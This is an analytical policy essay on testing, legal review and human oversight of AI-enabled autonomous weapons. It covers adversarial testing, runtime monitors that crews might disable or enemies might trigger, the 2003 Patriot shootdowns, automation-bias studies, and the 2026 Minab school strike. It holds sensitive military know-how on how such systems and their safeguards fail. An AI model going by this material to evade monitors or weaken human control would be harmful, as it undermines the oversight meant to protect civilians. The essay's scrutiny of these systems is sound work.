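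**The enemy looks for failures.** An enemy will search for conditions that make the weapon fail, but the zero-failure rule assumes that failures occur at random. Suppose a recognizer fails on one paint pattern in 1,000. Testers who chose patterns at random would still have about a 14 percent chance of missing that pattern after 2,000 trials. An enemy who discovered it could paint every truck that way, raising the failure rate from one in 1,000 to nearly 100 percent. No amount of random testing protects against this. Testers also need an opposing team to search for weaknesses, though that team may miss some.

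A weapon that targets people by recognizing faces, postures or movements may also lead them to disguise themselves, according to *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), a policy note for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. The note's questions for testers include whether such a system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and it warns that testing will be limited if the data are not detailed enough. For example, testers cannot find out whether the system recognizes a soldier with raised hands if their dataset labels every figure only "soldier" or "civilian".

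**Testing systems separately can miss failures that arise when they interact.** As Conn and colleagues explain, an error in one component can cause errors in others, and the cause is hard to trace because the components interact in complex ways. The same happens between weapons. Ten types of drone from different companies form 45 pairs, and testing each type alone covers none of them. One drone might treat another's sudden turn as an attack, or two might chase the same decoy and ignore the real target.

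**The software changes.** A test result applies to the version tested. If the Army retrained its radar recognizer every two weeks and wanted 299 live flights for each version, it would need 7,774 flights a year. Engineers sometimes change a model's behavior unintentionally, for example by compressing it to fit on a drone's small computer. The manual tells operational testers to consider this, which is sensible because a developer's high scores may come from the uncompressed model.

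### What better methods can repair

Engineers have partial remedies for all of these problems, and some are cheap.

The most dependable approach is to use the weapon in fewer conditions. If the Army approved its drone only for desert, clear weather and daylight, three of the six factors would drop out and 64 combinations would remain. The commander would get a less useful weapon, but with much better evidence behind it. The limits would then need to be enforced. Software can keep the drone inside a boundary on a map, and a light sensor can detect when the sun has set. But if the approval assumes that no civilian trucks in the area look like missile launchers, the drone probably cannot check that assumption, so a person must check it.

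In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of conditions so that a small number of runs covers the important interactions. With six factors at four levels each, about 20 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of levels from different factors, and 64 can include every possible trio. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director recommends such designs to get the most information from scarce resources. These designs are excellent at finding failures caused by two conditions together, such as a recognizer failing in snow at dusk. They may miss a failure that needs four conditions at once, and they cannot cover a factor that testers did not list. Running each combination once also gives little information about how often the weapon fails under those conditions.

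Simulation makes the 1.2 million trials possible. A computer can fly the drone all night over simulated towns, against more radars than the Army could assemble. DOT&E considers simulation necessary because live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", but it insists that testers check the simulation against physical tests. Without that check, a million runs will precisely measure the drone's performance only in the simulation, which may get details such as the color of trees wrong. In fiscal 2025 the office disapproved one master test plan and one individual test plan, both because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

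Validation also needs good models of enemy equipment, and these are scarce. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, recent programs for shipboard electronic warfare had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community. Rival countries are developing weapons faster than the department can build validated models of them. DOT&E wants more decoys and camouflage like the enemy's on live ranges, and a synthetic range for autonomous systems where testers could connect real hardware to a simulated battle.

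A runtime monitor is software that checks a weapon while it operates and stops it if it detects a problem. For example, it might make a drone abandon its attack when the camera image is unlike anything in the training data. This deals with some situations that no one tested. But the monitor makes errors too. If it stops too many good attacks, crews will want to switch it off, and an enemy could trigger it to protect a target. It will also miss the most deceptive cases, such as a civilian truck that looks exactly like a launcher, because nothing in the image is unusual.

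Staged fielding lets a service collect evidence from real operations while limiting the damage from mistakes. The drone could first fly unarmed and record what it would have attacked. Crews could then fly it armed but approve every target, and only later let it select targets without approval. The unarmed stage is especially valuable because it tests the recognizer on real traffic, though in peacetime that traffic includes few real enemies. Once the drone begins attacking, the evidence gets worse in one respect, because a drone that destroys the wrong truck may record a success and no one may ever inspect the wreck.

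Testers can take more risks when nobody is on board, and could deliberately push a drone until it crashed. In a report on testing military AI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that test safety policies account for the different risk to human life from uncrewed systems, to make testing more efficient. It also cautioned that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to performance in operations, so a higher score on a set of images does not guarantee a more useful weapon.

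The standard way to test an update is *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests on the new version. Retraining can make a recognizer better at finding launchers on civilian trucks but worse at recognizing tanks, and a large automated test would reveal this within hours. The manual requires testers to automate these tests as far as possible. Automation removes much of the need for 299 live flights every two weeks, provided engineers keep some to confirm that the automated results still hold.

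Old tests can detect only the problems they cover, however, and a test set gradually becomes less reliable as it is reused. If developers submit 20 versions and the testers keep telling them which scored best, the top version may owe part of its score to luck on those particular images, even though the developers never saw them. Testers therefore need to add new cases regularly. DoD Manual 5000.101 says that the independent test set should grow over time, which suggests that DOT&E anticipated the problem.

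Testers need the means to use the methods in their manuals. DOT&E reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating weapons against AI and other new technologies, though it expected the new manuals to help (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the department's first AI chief, also thought the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs constant updating (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*).

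### What recent tests have found

The best public evidence on how well the department tests its weapons comes from DOT&E, and it is mixed. The office oversaw 173 systems at the end of September 2025. That year it judged the quality of testing in 26 evaluations and found the tests adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar in the previous nine years.

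The results for the weapons themselves were worse than usual on two of three measures:

| DOT&E's judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

With so few systems in a year, these changes could be due to chance. Of the seven systems that were not fully effective, DOT&E rated four partly effective. Most of the programs it oversees, including trucks, ships and a personnel and pay system, are not AI-enabled weapons. The figures are still a useful baseline because they show how often the department's equipment falls short in operational tests even when engineers understand the technology well.

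Defenders of the procedures can point out that testers rated only four of 11 systems fully effective, so they are clearly not approving everything they see. But the reasons DOT&E gives for inadequate testing are the gaps that matter most for a learned recognizer. Some systems had no operational test before early fielding, and some of the tested systems were not representative of the ones that troops received. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office did not have enough data to make a full assessment. It also commonly attached conditions when it approved test plans, including for poor coverage of arctic and tropical environments.

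Military units can be ready to use a weapon before it undergoes operational testing. For example, DOT&E does not expect the AARGM-ER missile's initial operational testing until after the first units are ready to use it, which the Navy plans for early in fiscal 2027, according to FlightGlobal.

There is less public evidence about autonomous systems, and most of it comes from boats. In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to demonstrate its leading autonomous drone boats, made by the rivals Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another ran into its side, jumped over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the moving boat was traveling fast and had just hit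 a wave. Weeks earlier, in a test of another BlackSea boat, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water, Dawn reported.

TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributed the setbacks to software faults, communication failures and human error, and pointed to a need for better coordination between the boats' own software and outside systems. That fits the worry about interacting systems. Tests are meant to find such faults before a war, so the collision alone does not show that the procedures failed. That depends on whether engineers found the cause and then tested the same situation again.

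Later results were better. In December 2025, two autonomous boats built by the shipbuilder HII for the Marine Corps completed sea trials that included government-led assessments of their autonomy and runs in degraded conditions. *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (MarineLink, 2026), which drew on a company announcement, reports that the boats met the program's technical objectives. Novelly (2026) reported in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that a Saronic drone boat, which the Navy had deployed in March 2026, rescued the crew of a helicopter downed at sea.

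The rescue is an encouraging sign about a company whose boat had been in the collision less than a year earlier. But none of these boats was choosing targets to attack, and navigating to a helicopter crew is not evidence that a boat can tell a fishing boat from a minelayer. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of all the runs, including the uneventful ones, which the Navy does not appear to have published.

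## What a legal review of a weapon can establish

A weapon's test results also go to a military lawyer, who decides whether troops could use it lawfully. Lawyers review more weapons than the senior officials do, including the supervised guns that defend ships. The Army's regulation also has them review cyber weapons, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. But a weapon can pass this review fairly easily, and in the United States, software that only suggests targets does not get a legal review.

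### Article 36 and the American policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that has joined the treaty to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break any international law that binds that state. A *means* of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a surveillance system that supplies targets. A *method* is a way of fighting, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones.

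Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons. That makes it hard to argue that the duty to review weapons has become customary law, which would also bind countries outside the treaty. The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, says Article 36 is not customary law, but Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that it arguably is.

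Buchan takes a position between the two. The Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified, require states to "ensure respect" for IHL, and he argues that a government cannot do so without checking a weapon before its troops use it. He reads this duty as narrower than Article 36, which also covers the earlier stages of study and development. If he is right, the department could not lawfully abolish its reviews, though it could probably delay them until just before fielding.

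The American reviews rest on a written policy from October 1974, almost three years before governments adopted the Protocol. Army lawyers had approved a new armor-piercing ammunition as early as World War I, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's (2017) answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Today, one directive requires an authorized attorney to review every weapon the department intends to acquire, and another extends the requirement to modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

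The department has no single office for this work. Each service has its own rules.

| Service | Who reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| Army | The Judge Advocate General (the service's top uniformed lawyer), through the National Security Law Division | As early as possible before full-scale development, and again before the first production contract |
| Navy and Marine Corps | The Judge Advocate General of the Navy | While officials are deciding on the program |
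| Air Force | The Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, or the general counsel for the most secret programs | Before the Air Force acquires the weapon for use in a conflict |

The Navy and Air Force entries follow the department's 2017 answers, and some details may have changed since.

American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, with no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare, although a lawyer reviewing a weapon will often consider a new method proposed for it. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, Michael Meier, then the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, described what this policy leaves out. In a 2020 demonstration, the Army linked three programs. One turned satellite and other sensor data into targeting information, another helped identify targets, and a third matched each target to a weapon. Together they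 reduced the time between receiving sensor data and choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Meier wrote that none of the programs needed a weapons review, because a commander still decided whether to attack.

Buchan would classify similar Israeli software as a means of warfare, so a state bound by Article 36 would have to review it. The difference matters for the commission's claim because targeting software like Maven falls outside the senior review, and the legal review does not make up for that.

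### The questions a reviewer asks

Following the ICRC's recommended order, a reviewer first checks whether a specific ban covers the weapon. Treaties prohibit some weapons outright, such as blinding lasers, but no treaty bans a weapon just because it contains AI.

The lawyer then applies two general rules, which the department's *Law of War Manual* also sets out. One prohibits weapons designed to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that brings no military benefit. A warhead designed to wound with plastic fragments would break this rule because surgeons could not find the fragments on an X-ray, and plastic stops a soldier no better than steel. The other prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a military target. It is hard to imagine a lawful use for the balloon bombs that Japan released late in World War II, which crossed the Pacific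 wherever the wind took them.

If the weapon passes, the reviewer looks for rules that restrict its use. For example, Buchan thinks a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for attacks on unoccupied structures and vehicles.

In a legal review, AI mainly affects the question of whether a weapon is indiscriminate. A drone with an ordinary explosive warhead injures people in much the same way as shells that lawyers approved decades ago, regardless of how good its software is.

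### Why "can be used lawfully" is a weak finding

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) summarizes the American legal review as a check on whether a weapon "could be lawfully used". A weapon passes if it has one normal, lawful use. The commission's promise was broader, because it was about how the United States *will* use its weapons in every attack.

An artillery shell passes legal review because a crew can fire it at an enemy trench. If another crew fires the same type of shell into a crowded market, the approval was still correct. Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. The military relies on training, orders and courts-martial to prevent and punish attacks like the one on the market.

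This division of labor works less well when the weapon picks the target. Suppose the radar-hunting drone performs well in the desert but attacks one in five of the weather radars it finds near towns. It is not indiscriminate by nature, because the Army can use it lawfully in the desert. Unless the reviewer had restricted it to the desert, a crew could launch it near a town, follow the manual exactly and destroy civilian equipment without misusing the drone.

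### What the reviewer has to know about the software

A lawyer needs to know what a rifle's bullets do to a body before approving it. The drone does part of what IHL requires of a soldier, telling military targets from civilian ones, so its reviewer also needs evidence about how well it does this and where. Buchan writes that reviewers must understand the training process and the test results well enough to judge them, but need not be engineers.

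He worries that good results may not be enough, because if engineers cannot explain why a system tells combatants from civilians so well, its record may be "more luck than judgement". This seems too pessimistic about conditions that the testers have covered thoroughly. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they act, because trials have shown that they work. The worry is much more serious for untested conditions, where an explanation might be the only guide to what the system will do.

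Even with excellent data, the lawyer has no agreed error rate to judge the weapon against. In a 2019 blog article, the ICRC called the minimum level of predictability and reliability "a crucial question" to which IHL gives no clear answer. A single number would be difficult to justify, because the harm from an error depends on who is nearby. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) proposes judging reliability only for a particular task and user, which would rule out a general judgment of a weapon's reliability.

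In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that identifies enemy armored vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. The risk to school buses hardly matters over a battlefield with no civilians, but almost anyone would find the drone unacceptable over a town on a school morning.

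A software update can make it unclear whether a weapon's earlier legal review still applies. At a May 2025 symposium, lawyers and engineers considered a case in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognize them. Engineers could retrain the software in hours. Under Army rules, a legal opinion lapses when soldiers change a weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or expected effects. The Army might conclude that the old opinion still holds because the retrained weapon has the same purpose and warhead, even though it may now also attack farm trailers loaded with tires.

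Australia intends to keep its autonomous weapons under legal review throughout their service. Buchan would require a new review only after a "material" change, such as letting a network-defense program strike back at an attacker's computers, but not after a change like making a drone lighter to save fuel. This test saves a lot of work, but for learned software it should also consider changes in the pattern of errors, not just changes in purpose. Testers could alert the lawyer if regression tests showed that the weapon had begun to mistake new kinds of civilian objects for targets.

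A system that keeps learning after launch is harder to review. The ICRC argues that the legal review of such a system would in effect become invalid as soon as troops deployed it, because the weapon in the field would no longer be the one the lawyer examined. The simplest remedy is to switch off learning during missions and treat each retrained version as an update.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

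How much a reviewer can settle before fielding is different for each of the three main rules.

**Distinction** is the easiest to test, but only for some targets. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so testers can show a recognizer thousands of tanks and buses and count its mistakes. A bridge is a military objective only if its location, purpose or use makes it one. It may be a lawful target while enemy supply trucks are crossing it and an unlawful one after the enemy has left the area and only refugees use it, even though it looks the same. A reviewer could reasonably approve a drone to find tanks by itself and require a person to choose any bridge it attacks.

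Proportionality depends heavily on the particular attack. Testers can measure how far a warhead throws fragments and how close to its aim point it lands, which gives planners a good idea of what an explosion would do to people at various distances. But testing can't establish how many people will be there or how much destroying the target will matter that day.

Trumbull describes a weapon that spends 24 hours searching 100 square miles for tanks. The commander who launches it does not know whether it will find one in an open field or on a city street. One way to handle this is to plan for the worst place in the area. If an attack beside the busiest market would cause excessive harm, the commander must shrink the area, choose other hours or use another weapon. The reviewer can require that assessment but cannot carry it out, because the review takes place years before anyone knows where the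 weapon will be used.

The **precautions** a commander can take depend partly on the weapon's design, so tests can show whether the necessary options will be available. For example, if an abort signal takes two seconds to reach a diving drone and the drone needs four more to turn away, an operator must notice an ambulance at least six seconds before impact to abort in time. A reviewer who thinks that is too long can ask for a faster link. But other factors depend on the particular attack, including whether anyone is watching the video, whether jamming has cut the link, and whether the commander could have waited until the street was empty.

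### The argument for early lawyers and conditions of use

Those who think reviews can work for AI want lawyers to advise during development as well as approve or reject the finished product. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, where engineers could consult them from the start. They point out that when review waits until the end of development, officials fall behind the technology, and if they find a defect, engineers must rework every version built on top of it. A lawyer who sees an early design for Trumbull's drone could ask for an adjustable search area before anyone has written the navigation software.

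The advisers would work at the company's discretion and add no oversight. That would make the scheme easier for industry to accept, but the firms that most need advice could decline it. The final reviewer should be a different lawyer, because someone who has spent two years helping to shape a weapon may be reluctant to find fault with it.

In their Lieber Institute article, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both Army officers, call the centralized review process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with battlefield changes. They propose, among other things, that headquarters review a base system and lawyers in the theater of war review modifications to it. This could work for simple modifications, such as new tires on a tank. But those lawyers would be advising a commander who badly wants the modification, and they may have no engineers to consult, a problem Buchan also sees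 with battlefield reviews.

A legal review could help guide the lawful use of a weapon as well as screen out unlawful weapons. Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is accurate. If engineers cannot show that a system is predictable enough, Buchan would have reviewers restrict it to defense or to stable settings, require direct human control, or refuse approval.

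But conditions on a weapon's use depend on assumptions that can fail. Trumbull suggests that commanders could launch the drone that mistakes school buses for armored vehicles only at night, when few children would be aboard, and keep it 500 feet away from schools, where buses usually park. This makes sense if people keep their peacetime habits, but families fleeing a besieged town might well travel at night in a school bus. An empty bus is also still a civilian object, so launching at night reduces the likely deaths without making the drone any better at distinguishing civilian objects from military objectives.

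### The argument that reviews cannot carry this weight

The ICRC values legal reviews as a safeguard but says they cannot replace internationally agreed limits on autonomy. Article 36 requires a reviewer to determine whether some uses of a weapon would be illegal, and the ICRC argues that a reviewer cannot do this if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. Each government also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough a review was.

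In principle, a lawyer who cannot predict a weapon's behavior should refuse to approve it, and the review would then have worked. But this requires lawyers willing to stop a weapon that commanders want, and the department describes their role fairly modestly. It told SIPRI that lawyers support the acquisition process and do not lead it.

Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza to suggest people and buildings to attack, could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review. In their view, the main problem was how the military used them, because software that produces very large numbers of targets changes the speed and scale of a campaign. A lawyer who examined one recommendation at a time might find nothing wrong.

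Buchan is more hopeful about a related Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks suspected fighters to their homes. He thinks the reviewer should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of it before each strike. Such a warning could influence an officer who has time to act on it, but an army that bought software to attack faster will be under pressure to rush the estimates.

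A system's function can also change without any change to its code. Assaad and Dorsey cite Maven, which began as a tool for analyzing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. They argue that such a shift should trigger a fresh review. That review would happen only if someone noticed the shift and told the lawyers.

### A weapon approved only for the open sea

Suppose the Navy develops an armed drone boat that searches for enemy warships and attacks them without further approval. In tests it rarely confuses warships with tankers or container ships, but close to ports it sometimes attacks ferries. The lawyer reviewing the weapon approves it only for the open sea, defined as water more than 50 nautical miles from any coast and outside the main shipping lanes.

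This condition is a good one because it excludes the ferries and most other coastal traffic, and a commander can check it on a chart. A lawyer who joined the project early could also have asked engineers to build the boundary into the software. At 20 knots, a boat that has lost satellite navigation could cross those 50 miles and reach the coast in two and a half hours. If it disables its weapons after 30 minutes without a reliable position, it can travel no more than 10 miles while still armed. Testers can verify this and check whether false navigation signals would make the boat register a position far out at sea when it was closer to shore.

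After the approval, the people who use the boat still have to check the area before each patrol, and probably during it. Fishing fleets, research vessels and hospital ships all sail on the open sea. An enemy warship may have just picked up 300 survivors from a sunken passenger ship, which would change the proportionality of an attack, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The lawyer cannot know about either in advance.

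If the enemy keeps its warships 30 miles from shore, commanders will want to use the boat there. If they first ask for new tests and a new review, the procedure is working as Buchan intends, but if they decide that 50 miles was only a guideline, the lawyer's condition protects nobody. The legal review has made lawful use much easier in one setting, but it cannot establish that the Navy will use the boat only in that setting.

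### When nobody foresaw the harm

Suppose the boat is 80 miles out and operating within every condition of its approval when it sinks a civilian research ship. The ship's new mast looks like a warship's radar, and no one had thought to test the boat against anything like it.

Albader (2023) argues that the acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state, and that the state is responsible even when a violation of international law results from a weapon's malfunction. SIPRI (2022) likewise concluded that a state could be responsible for any violation of IHL that its agents commit in developing or using an autonomous weapon.

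Both statements assume a violation, but lawyers can disagree about whether the sinking was one. Trumbull notes that IHL requires reasonable, good-faith decisions based on the information people had or should have had, and does not impose strict liability for civilian harm. On that view, if the Navy tested the boat properly and the commander checked the area, the sinking may be a terrible accident that broke no rule of IHL, as a soldier's honest and reasonable mistake may be. The opposing view is that the duty not to attack civilian ships binds the state whatever its officers believed, so the sinking itself is the violation. The law of state responsibility does not settle this by itself, because it has no general requirement of fault, and whether fault is needed depends on the particular rule at issue.

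Under the first view, a navy could benefit from running fewer tests, since it would foresee fewer failures. The words "should have had" are the main protection against this. If a reasonable test program would have included ships with unusual masts, the Navy cannot use its failure to test them as a defense. An investigator would therefore want the legal review and the test data behind it, which may show that the Navy took proper care or that it approved the boat on too little evidence.

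A government might instead plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to obey the law. The defense would be weak because the Navy chose to launch a weapon that selects its own targets and arguably accepted the risk of a mistake.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako doubts that state responsibility will help victims much. He thinks a system's unpredictable actions are hard to attribute to a state when nobody specifically directed them. Albader's position seems better on this point, since an officer launched the boat on the state's behalf. Mako is more persuasive about the practical obstacles. State immunity may block the ship owners' claim, and even if a court hears it, the software and training data may be classified.

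Prosecuting someone would be harder still, since nobody intended or foresaw the sinking. But once investigators find the cause, the Navy knows that every other boat with the same software has the same fault. If officers keep launching those boats without repairing them or imposing a new restriction, they cannot claim that the next sinking was unforeseen.

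## Whether human judgment during use makes up for what review misses

A lawyer who approves a drone boat for the open sea cannot know that a particular warship will have survivors on its deck. Defenders of the procedures accept this but argue that review only has to establish that a weapon is sound and that people can use it lawfully, because a commander or operator will judge each use. That person remains responsible for the result and works under rules of engagement, the orders that set out whom a force may attack, with what weapons and with whose permission.

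Armies have always left judgments about when to use rifles and artillery to the people using them. Dividing responsibility between reviewers and users in this way is sensible if the user knows something about the situation that the reviewers did not and has enough time to act on it. An officer who sees only what the software displays and has a few seconds to respond can give formal approval but can add little judgment.

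### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the standard requires someone to assess the setting, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that its use will be careful and consistent with the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate autonomously.

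For the imagined radar-hunting drone, the commander would do nearly all of this before launch. The commander would use intelligence to estimate which enemy and civilian radars are in the area, check whether the terrain and weather match the conditions in which the Army tested the drone, and judge how bad an explosion would be at the likeliest sites. The commander would then set the boundary and the timer. After that, the commander may have nothing left to decide for 40 minutes, so the judgment is only as good as the commander's forecast of what the drone will meet.

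American delegates in Geneva defend the standard's flexibility because weapons and missions differ. In their Lieber Institute article, Mako and Al-Thani describe a destroyer in the Red Sea that launches a loitering munition toward a suspected hostile vessel. Software tracks the vessel and any small boats near it, and the operator decides whether to attack. This arrangement easily meets the standard, but a munition that made the final choice itself could also meet it.

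Many other governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." The British campaign group Article 36 popularized it from 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. A rule requiring a person to approve every engagement would be stricter than either meaningful human control or the Department's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment."

| Standard | What a person has to do | If jamming cuts the drone's radio link after launch |
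|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Decide with care how, when, where and why to use the weapon | The drone may attack within the limits the commander set |
| Meaningful human control | Understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to limit its effects; some versions also require a way to intervene | Under some versions tight limits are enough, and under others the drone must give up |
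| Approval of every engagement | Approve each target before the attack | The drone must not attack |

Congress may move American policy toward control. The Senate's defense bill would require "ultimate human responsibility", which Wilbanks and Chappell report includes the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". A commander who has lost contact with a drone can do none of these things, so a literal reading could rule out an attack that the directive now permits. Wilbanks and Chappell also point out that none of the Senate proposals specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. An operator who lacks these can have full authority to stop an attack but no good reason to use it.

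### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents in the invasion of Iraq show how that can happen. On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its transponder had failed.

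The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad, the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when it changed course.

On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was tracking what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

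The Defense Science Board, the department's advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that its operation was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In this war, Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the computer had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. The detector on a road full of civilian vehicles has the same problem, although Patriot had a trained crew monitoring it.

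The board recommended more operator involvement, together with changes to the software, displays and training. Those changes matter as much as operator involvement, because the crew that shot down the Tornado was already involved and needed better grounds for doubting what the screen showed.

Patriot also ran on conventional software with rules that engineers had written, so investigators could find the faulty criteria afterward. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, notes that a learned system has no such list of rules to inspect. Operators of a learned system may have even less idea when to distrust it.

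### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence *automation bias*. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice although other information contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which were always correct. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. The few times the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it noticed 59 percent of the problems, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid wrongly told students to act, about 65 percent of their responses followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

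Soldiers have more at stake than students and much more training, but experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

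*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent. Training in AI therefore did not prevent the flawed advice from lowering scores, though the trial was small and did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones.

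Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). More than 500 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember whether one of them was an enemy and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Participants had good reason to be unsure of what they had seen so briefly, so an analyst who can look at the picture again should do better.

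People's trust in AI varies with their experience of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance leveled off with greater knowledge, which suggests that a short introductory course could do more harm than good.

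Few published experiments have tested military targeting staff doing their real jobs, so these numbers cannot predict how often an American officer would approve a bad target. But the effect appears among students, doctors and the general public, so the department would need evidence before assuming its own people are unaffected.

### The strikes on Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Wilbanks and Chappell cite reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people work on targets at once and planners had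 prepared some of the targets years earlier.

On that first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and a pharmacy beside it. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

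The department has not published its findings, so the public has to rely on officials speaking anonymously for what they contain. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In May, the head of the command told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before November 3. The findings do not appear to have been released by early December.

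Bloomberg had given the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarized its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated imagery and staff cuts, so Erfan's headline overstates the evidence.

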